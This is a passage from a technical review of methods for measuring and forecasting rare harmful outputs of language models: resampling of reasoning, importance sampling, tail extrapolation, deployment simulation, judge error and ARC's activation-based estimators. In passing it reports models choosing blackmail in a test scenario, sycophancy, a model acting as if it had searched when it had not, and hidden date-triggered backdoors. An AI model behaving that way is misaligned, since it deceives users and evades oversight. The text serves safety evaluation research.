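Other researchers have tested the effect of reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling until the model produced a sentence with the desired meaning, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. In the blackmail scenario, sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought mostly had effects near zero. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

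The same sentence in the same place has the same effect whoever wrote it, so the difference must come from which sentences they used and where. The resampled sentences probably fitted the surrounding text better. Models ignored 11% of them, compared with 25% to 28% of the others, but changed plan immediately only slightly more often after a resampled sentence.

Resampling can also detect an influence that the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of each chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences,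 so a search for a single fork would miss this kind of influence. The hint had biased many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in chains with hints.

### Which causal claims resampling supports

Resampling supports a strong causal claim about how a sentence affects the outcome. Everything before the cut is fixed, and the model's next tokens depend only on the preceding text and random draws, so no hidden difference between two sets of continuations can explain a change in their outcomes. The claim covers the sentence's total effect, including its effect through everything the model writes afterwards, but only for that prompt and that earlier text. The effect can be large or negligible depending on what replaces the sentence.

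Resampling does not explain the mechanism inside the network, and two models could have the same fork for different internal reasons. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures based on attention. Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, and the sentences that received most of this attention tended to have larger effects on later ones, but the average correlation was only 0.22. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampled effects. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects, but correlations this low mean that neither method can replace the other.

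*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) connects a few forks to a specific internal direction, which favours common words much as some of the token-frequency neurons do. In one mathematics problem, Llama 3.2 3B wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers weakened the direction, the model wrote "invited" instead and reached the right answer. They present three such cases as illustrations, not as proof that the direction explains forks in general. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses resampled probabilities of a behaviour to study how a model represents that behaviour before it appears in the text.

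### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and random draws

A fork shows where an answer becomes uncertain, but not whether a clearer question or more knowledge would have settled it. Taparia and colleagues separately measured how much answers vary across paraphrases of the question, fine-tuned copies of the model, and repeated draws. They recommend that the system ask the user to clarify if rewording changes the answer, look up the facts if the fine-tuned copies disagree, and change the decoding method if repeated draws disagree.

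In one example from Taparia and colleagues, the question is which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The model's answers to five paraphrases had a semantic entropy of 0.72, about the entropy in bits of a four-to-one split. The question is clear and has one answer, yet Taparia and colleagues call this input ambiguity. The model was sensitive to the wording, perhaps because it barely knew the fact, and asking the user to clarify would not help. Conversely, if a question had two readings, every paraphrase kept both, and the model always chose the same one, the measured ambiguity would be zero.

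The measures still help predict errors on trivia. For Llama 3 8B, the best predictor was disagreement between repeated draws, which was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the best predictor was disagreement between paraphrases, with a figure of 76%. When both measures were low, 17% of answers were wrong, compared with 83% when both were high.

Their results for school mathematics are doubtful. Calibration errors reach 0.92, which could happen only if uncertainty scores were near zero while almost every answer was marked wrong, or the reverse. Gemma 3 27B solves most such problems, so either the grading or the grouping of answers probably failed.

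### Attributing a response to words in the prompt

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, measure how much each prompt token contributes to the probability of a response. For a response r, a prompt p and the token at position i, the score is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is an average over every token w that could fill the gap:

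Σ P(r | p with w at position i) · B(w)

Here B(w) is the probability of w given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only forwards, so they do not provide this probability directly, but Bayes' rule gives it up to a constant:

B(w) ∝ P(w | text before) · P(text after | text before, w)

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9. If the country were unknown, the rest of the prompt would make France 20% likely, and the other countries would lead to "Paris" 1% of the time. The probability of "Paris" without knowing the country is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, so the score for "France" is log(0.9/0.188), or about 1.6 nats.

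A negative score means the response would be more likely if the token were unknown. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B a prompt that began with the label "Passage", followed by a sentence about the Cassini space probe and a question about its launch date. The model's response was garbled but included the right year. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the calculation suggested "Sentence" as a better label. With that change, the response began "The answer is 1997."

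The average in the formula's denominator includes the original token, so the score can never exceed −log B of that token. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% certain, its score is at most 0.01, however much the response depends on it. Shilpika and colleagues found that scores near zero mostly occur where the prompt allows few replacements. They suggest using this pattern to judge how well a model has learned its training distribution, but the pattern follows partly from how the score is defined.

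They tested only eight small models on seven prompts. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it evaluates the prompt and response once for every token in the vocabulary, at each position. GPT-2, one of the smallest models, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Unlike resampling, this method can explain a response that the model would almost never produce, because it computes the response's probability without having to sample it. But it needs the exact text of the response. A harmful request may have millions of possible harmful answers, and the score explains the probability of only one wording rather than their total probability.

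### Rare outcomes

With resampling, an outcome has to appear in the samples before anyone can explain it. If its probability is 0.001, the chance that 100 continuations all miss it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If an outcome occurs in about 1 in 1,000 continuations, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 continuations from each point where the text is cut off. The original forking-paths analysis would also miss many rare forks because it ignored tokens with a probability below 5%.

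A rare outcome can create false forks too. Suppose its probability stays at 0.001 throughout a chain of 144 sentences. With 100 continuations at each cut, the outcome will appear by chance at about 14 cuts, and the estimated probability at each of these will be at least 1%, ten times the true value. Pooling all 14,400 continuations would give a reasonable estimate of the overall rate, but would not show which sentences matter.

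A researcher needs about 1,000 continuations from before a sentence and another 1,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold rise in probability, from 0.001 to 0.01, with a 5% significance test. Doing this for every sentence in a chain of 4,200 tokens would take roughly 300 million tokens.

It helps to start from a known harmful response, as Macar and colleagues did with blackmail. Near the end of such a response, harm is almost certain, so resampling can find the sentences that raised its probability from 10% to 90%. Earlier increases remain hard to detect. If one sentence raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% and another from 1% to 10%, both multiply it by ten, but 100 continuations will usually reveal only the second increase. A developer who wants to stop the response early would need to know about the first.

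## Sampling studies and statistical forecasts of rare harmful outputs

To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, researchers send it the same prompt many times and count the harmful responses. When harmful responses are too rare to count, they sample from an altered model and correct for the difference, or extrapolate from the riskiest prompts they have tested. These methods don't explain why the model gives harmful answers, but resampling can show which sentences led to one that somebody has already found.

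### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. The requests included no wording meant to get around safeguards. For each request, the researchers collected one answer by greedy decoding and 10,000 by temperature sampling. A language model fine-tuned as a judge rated every answer from 0 to 1, and answers rated 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

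| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking changed with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, Llama answered more of them harmfully. This can happen when one model has a moderate risk on a few requests and the other has a tiny risk on many, like the brittle and erratic chatbots described earlier.

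The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because a request counts as harmful if even one of its 10,000 answers is flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that the model always refused would still count as harmful 63% of the time. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower, at most about 2 in 100,000 if its mistakes were spread evenly over Olmo's answers. It may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

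### Importance sampling

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt risk is

R(x) = Σ p(y | x) h(y)

Ordinary sampling draws responses from p and averages h. Importance sampling draws them from q, an altered copy of the model that shows the behaviour more often. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the sum unchanged:

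R(x) = Σ q(y | x) · [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] · h(y)

This is now an average over the copy's responses. With k responses y₁, …, y_k from the copy, the estimate is

R̂(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y | x) / q(y | x)

If the copy can produce every harmful response the original can, each term has an expected value of R(x), so the average is an unbiased estimate of R(x). Anyone with access to both models can easily compute the weights, because each model assigns a probability to any text.

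Suppose a model answers a request harmfully with probability 0.0001, and a copy of the model is altered so that every harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely. The copy then answers harmfully 20% of the time, so about 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful. Each harmful answer is weighted by 1/2,000 to correct for the alteration, which gives an estimate of (100/2,000)/500 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 9%. Sampling from the original model would require more than a million answers to reach the same accuracy.

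In practice, the savings are smaller because the weights vary. Suppose half of the model's harmful answers are of a kind the copy writes only once in 100,000 answers. A run of 500 answers will miss that kind 99.5% of the time and give an estimate of about half the true risk. In the other 0.5% of runs, a single answer with a weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 0.01, which is 100 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because these errors average out across runs, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low.

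In tests by Angell and colleagues, 1,000 samples from the altered copy mostly gave the same risk estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall the method reduced the sampling needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They also estimated how often two of the models hallucinated or were sycophantic (told users what they wanted to hear). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and helped most with sycophancy, the rarer of the two. But the comparison on harmful requests excluded any request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹².

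### Small changes of wording

Estimates that needed less computation let Angell and colleagues study how risk depends on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the models. The estimated risk often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

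Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the increase, but ordinary sampling confirmed that much of it was real. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the riskiest rewordings, so the risk of a single wording does not reliably indicate the risk of a topic.

### Sampling only from the original model

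*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered copy of the model. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at fixed points to group similar unfinished responses, using the model's activations early on and a harm score later. It then continues about the same number of responses from every group, so it samples a small but dangerous group far more than ordinary sampling would. To correct for this, each response has a weight, and the continuations of a group share that group's total weight. For example, if 10 of 1,000 equally weighted responses form a group, their total weight is 0.01, and 100 continuations of them would each have a weight of 0.0001. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses, and it is unbiased however the method forms the groups.

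They compared this method with Angell and colleagues' estimator on a small model that writes children's stories, about one in 80,000 of which was toxic. Angell's estimates were 35% too high on average, while the best versions of the new method were within 5%. The comparison is weak because the reference value rests on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, which gives it an error of roughly 28%, and because the estimates varied between runs by more than the toxicity rate.

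Better evidence comes from changing the definition of harm after sampling. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as harmful, then reused the old samples. The error of Angell's estimator rose from 3% to 58%, while the best versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. The altered copy had focused on the original kind of harm and seldom wrote stories of the newly included kind. This matters because companies revise their safety rules, and a developer may not have thought of every kind of harm before testing.

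### From per-prompt risk to harms per day

The expected number of harmful responses in a day is the sum, over all prompts, of the number of times users send a prompt multiplied by its risk. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for help with a certain crime, which makes 25,000 such messages a day, and that the risk depends on the wording as follows:

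| Wording | Messages per day | Per-prompt risk | Expected harmful responses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 22,500 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Less common | 2,475 | 0.001 | 2.5 |
| Rare | 25 | 0.2 | 5 |

The total is about 7.5 harmful responses a day, or about 2,700 a year. Two thirds of them come from a wording that makes up 0.1% of the requests. A tester who samples 500 of these requests has a 61% chance of missing that wording entirely. A tester who misses it would estimate the total at about 2.5 a day, however precisely they measured the risk of each prompt.

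### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the risks of prompts that nobody has tested. They call the risk of each prompt its elicitation probability. Their forecast is about risk as new prompts arrive, unlike the power law for repeated attempts at the same requests.

They first convert each risk R into a score:

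s = −log(−log R)

A probability can't exceed 1, but this score has no upper limit, so extrapolating it never produces an impossible probability. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. It shows that if the highest of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family and a tail that falls off exponentially, so that for high scores

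log P(score > s) ≈ as + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

s(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it is multiplied by two thirds when the prompts are ten times rarer. A straight line means that the same happens at each further tenfold step. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a risk above 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%), and one in 100,000 a risk above 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%).

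Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest per-prompt risk among n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of n prompts once, or 1 − Π(1 − Rᵢ).

For their main tests, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk in sets of 10,000 to 500,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. Their baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the tested prompts. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the corresponding factor in brackets.

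| Forecast | Extrapolation from the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 (47 times) | 2.37 (235 times) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 (6 times) | 3.66 (4,500 times) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.29 (19 times) | 2.52 (330 times) |

Extrapolating from the tail beat the baseline on all three. The baseline is fitted mostly to ordinary prompts, which predicted the extremes poorly. It also erred in the more dangerous direction, underestimating the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

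The forecasts are still rough. They were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions, forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5. Assuming that the riskiest tested prompt would remain the riskiest gave an error of about a factor of 3.

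Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should have an expensive model write a few attack prompts or a cheap one write many. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same option, the one that was right most often.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast without extrapolating. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts with a risk of at most τ, then

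P(at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst risk in the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts, and the held-out prompts closely resembled the tested ones. The method also fails when no tested prompt exceeds τ, which is when a forecast is most useful. F(τ) is then 1, so the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero for any number of prompts. Their estimates could still replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' method, which misses every harmful answer worded differently from those sentences.

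### A tail that changes shape

A straight line fitted to ten points is reliable only if the tail stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out what happens when it doesn't. They divide the error in the forecast of the highest score into three main parts:

forecast − actual ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds of prompt

The noise comes from the random choice of test prompts. It tends to push the forecast up because of how Jones and colleagues assign a rarity to each of the top ten scores. This fits their finding that only a minority of forecasts were underestimates. Curvature can push the forecast either way. If the scores follow a normal distribution, very high scores are rarer than the line implies and the forecast is too high, while a heavier tail makes it too low. A dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test set always makes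 the forecast too low, as with the rare wording in the calculation above.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. No forecasting method can correct this error if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

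Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model on the forecast error, so that its tail follows the forecast line more closely. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely altered the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Training against a risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in thousands of longer replies to a version of the game with stricter instructions, and found no leaks.

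### Prompts that differ from the test

All these forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two prompt distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have completely different worst cases, given enough prompts. A new attack that makes up one message in a million hardly changes the distribution, but it could account for most of the harm. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on prompts from a different distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

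The best evidence on real traffic comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and compared them with the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the company has begun using the method in its safety reviews.

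Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation may arise because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the forecast was about as accurate overall as the simulation, although the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half. The simulation's largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

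Williams and colleagues estimate that most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product, and that changes in the prompts alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. But they studied successive versions of one product over a few months, and they warn against expecting the same after a big change in what a model can do.

The method also counts failures without extrapolating, so it can't measure very rare ones. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Finding no failures in a million conversations rules out only rates above about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. If that rate applied to each message, there could still be up to about 7,500 failures a day among 2.5 billion daily messages.

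### Mistakes by the judge

Researchers can't read millions of responses, so a language model usually decides which ones are harmful. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse the effect of its mistakes on the measured rate of forbidden posts at Pinterest. If the true rate is θ, and the judge flags a fraction r of harmful items and a fraction f of harmless ones, then

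measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When harm is rare, false alarms matter most. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are harmless. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating r and f from human-labelled responses and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the result. This works for common errors but is impractical for very rare harm. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. The measured rate would then be about 100 times too high. To correct it to within half the true rate, researchers would need to label about 400 million harmless responses by hand.

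Having people check only the flagged responses takes far less work and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failures in a system that handles transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations and raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is about 50%. If it flags none, no formula can recover the true rate from its flags.

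Importance sampling has these problems too. It gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would flag the original model's responses, but this equals the rate of harm only if the judge is right.

### How often, but not why

A developer can use an accurate rate to decide whether to release a model, but not to decide what to fix. Phi-4's risk on the question about xenophobic attitudes rose by a factor of about 200,000 when the wording changed. The estimates don't show whether the original wording contained a word that triggers refusals, or whether the model interpreted the new version as a different kind of request. Two models with identical per-prompt risks would get identical forecasts even if one failed because its safety training didn't cover a topic and the other because it followed instructions too readily.

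Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish estimating the probability of rare outputs from exploring what those outputs are like. Exploration requires examples, and importance sampling produces many, but they come from the altered copy of the model. The weights correct only for how often these harmful responses occur, so studying how the copy produced one may explain the copy and not the original. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the original model generates every token, so its harmful responses are a better starting point for resampling. Extrapolation supplies no examples. In the calculation with 1,000 tested prompts, it predicts that one prompt in a million has a risk above 6%, but it doesn't show what such a prompt might be.

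## Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Extrapolating from the riskiest tested prompts works only if some of those prompts have a measurable risk. A model might respond safely to every tested prompt and still fail catastrophically on a few others. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that researchers could estimate the probability of such a failure from the network's structure, without finding a prompt that causes it.

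### Multiplying small probabilities

Let M(x) be a model's output for an input x, and let C be a catastrophe detector, a function that equals 1 for catastrophic outputs and 0 for all others. If inputs come from a distribution D, the quantity to estimate is

P[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together with probability

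10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A few million samples give a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

The answer depends heavily on whether the three conditions are independent, which researchers would have to establish by understanding the network. If the same internal feature triggers all three, they always occur together, and the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent.

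*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who sample ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong, but the computation that checks the date would be somewhere in the weights. ARC argues that a rough estimate of the probability of a catastrophic action would be enough to expose such a model. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a model with a hidden trigger should be much more likely to produce one than a harmless model, which should almost never do so by accident.

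### A test with single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem with known answers. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose the prediction of one particular token as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

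The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words, Python code ending in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. The random tokens in a prompt were independent, so most prompts were nonsense. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

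### Quadratic logit decomposition

The method closest to ARC's ideas, quadratic logit decomposition, works on the last activation vector v, just before the model converts it into logits.

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record v for each.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The formula is u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is the mean of the vectors and AAᵀ is their covariance matrix.
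3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target token win, and call its direction d.
4. Split each whitened vector into a, the part along d, and b, everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and count the fraction of these n² vectors for which the target token has the highest logit.

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 prompts and none produces the target token, so ordinary sampling gives an estimate of zero. One prompt has an unusually large a and another has an unusually favourable b, and combining these two values produces the token. If this is the only success among the million possible pairings of a and b, the new estimate is one in a million.

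With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the prompts Wu and Hilton ran to find the true probabilities. The program doesn't have to check them all, because for any given b, the target token wins exactly when the size of a falls within a certain interval. The program sorts the a's by size once, then looks up how many fall inside the interval for each b.

The method helps most if a and b contribute equally to the rare event. With normally distributed parts, detecting an event of probability one in a billion takes about 30,000 samples if the contributions are equal, 100,000 if one part counts twice as much, and a billion if only one part matters. The choice of d therefore matters, because a covers only the direction d and b covers the other 511.

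### Input search did better

Wu and Hilton compared this with two methods that search for prompts producing the target token. Both use importance sampling over prompts instead of responses. Independent-token search adjusts each token's probability at each position separately, using gradients to estimate how much that token would raise the target's logit. Random-walk search replaces one token at a time and favours prompts that give the target a higher logit. As a simple baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

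If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose probabilities they knew. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

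| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Input search performed best overall, and quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Using many more samples improved the decomposition up to a point, but it still did worse than input search. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the assumption that a and b are independent, because an uneven split between a and b would stop mattering with enough samples.

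This is a negative result for ARC's approach. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the two it tested.

Wu and Hilton argue for continuing this work partly because input search can't solve some problems. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. If a model computed this function and one particular string were catastrophic, finding an input that produces that string would be infeasible. But treating the output as random immediately gives the string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

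They also hope to train models to lower an estimate based on activations, which might prevent failures for which nobody has found a prompt. Training a model to lower an estimate from input search amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the model is trained on the bad prompts that the search found.

### Uncorrelated activations can still be dependent

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated. If the activations were jointly normal, a and b would also be independent. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that activations in language models are heavy-tailed, and a few dimensions have far larger values than the rest. They found such dimensions in Wu and Hilton's small models too.

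Two simple cases show how this can go wrong. Suppose a and b are single numbers that equal zero on most prompts, and the target token appears only if both equal 3. In the first case, on one prompt in 1,000, each number is either 3 or −3, with independent signs. Their correlation is zero, and both equal 3 on one prompt in 4,000. Each equals 3 on one prompt in 2,000, so combining values from different prompts gives an estimate of one in 4 million, which is 1,000 times too low.

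In the second case, one prompt in 1,000 makes only one of the two numbers jump, and each number is equally likely to be the one that does. The correlation is again zero. The estimate is now one in 16 million, but the target token is impossible because the two numbers never equal 3 together.

Dependence can therefore push the estimate either way. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, quadratic logit decomposition mostly overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens.

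### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. They define a score s as the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when s is above zero. For rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1})

The method starts with many activation vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations. It picks L₁ so that a reasonable share of the vectors pass, then replaces the others with copies of those that passed. To spread the copies over the region above L₁, it moves them in small random steps and rejects any step that would take a vector below L₁. The process repeats with higher thresholds until s reaches zero. If half the vectors pass each time, 30 stages reach a probability of about one in a billion.

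The method fits a Student's t distribution to each whitened coordinate, which allows for heavy tails. In tuning, using a normal distribution instead typically made the loss about five times as high. But the method still treats the coordinates as independent, so it would also misjudge both of the cases above. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this and attribute some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, to a mismatch between the fitted tails and the real ones. The random steps can also lead to activations that no actual prompt would produce.

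### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu object to the curve that Wu and Hilton used to correct estimates of zero, because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own loss stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents an infinite loss. They weight the tokens so that the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of q to p. The parameter α sets the relative cost of underestimates. At 1.5, being too low by some factor costs about as much as being too high by the same factor. At 2, with ε set to zero, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's loss.

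The choice of α can reverse a ranking. The table compares two imaginary estimators, ignoring ε:

| Estimator | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Five times too high for half the tokens, five times too low for the rest | 1.37 | 1.60 |

The second estimator is closer to the truth for every token, but it loses at α = 2 because its underestimates become so expensive.

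In the experiments, multilevel splitting had the lowest loss at α = 1.5 on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, which let it beat multilevel splitting at α = 2. Input search often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's fitted curve had turned those zeros into positive estimates.

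Parulekar and Liu conclude that a safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. An auditor could also multiply a less biased estimate by a chosen safety factor, which would make the degree of caution explicit. The comparison is least certain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the "true" value has an error of nearly 50%.

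### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that, for every network architecture, some estimator can do at least as well as sampling with about the same amount of computation, if it receives a short explanation of the particular network's structure. In ARC's first version of the principle, a sampler runs a network f on 1/ε² random inputs, which gives an average squared error of ε² Var[f]. The estimator may take as long as the sampler, up to a constant factor, and must satisfy

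(estimate − E[f])² ≤ ε² Var[f]

The method must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces the answer from the network's structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, says the term has no clear definition but gives the rule that a mechanistic method must never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

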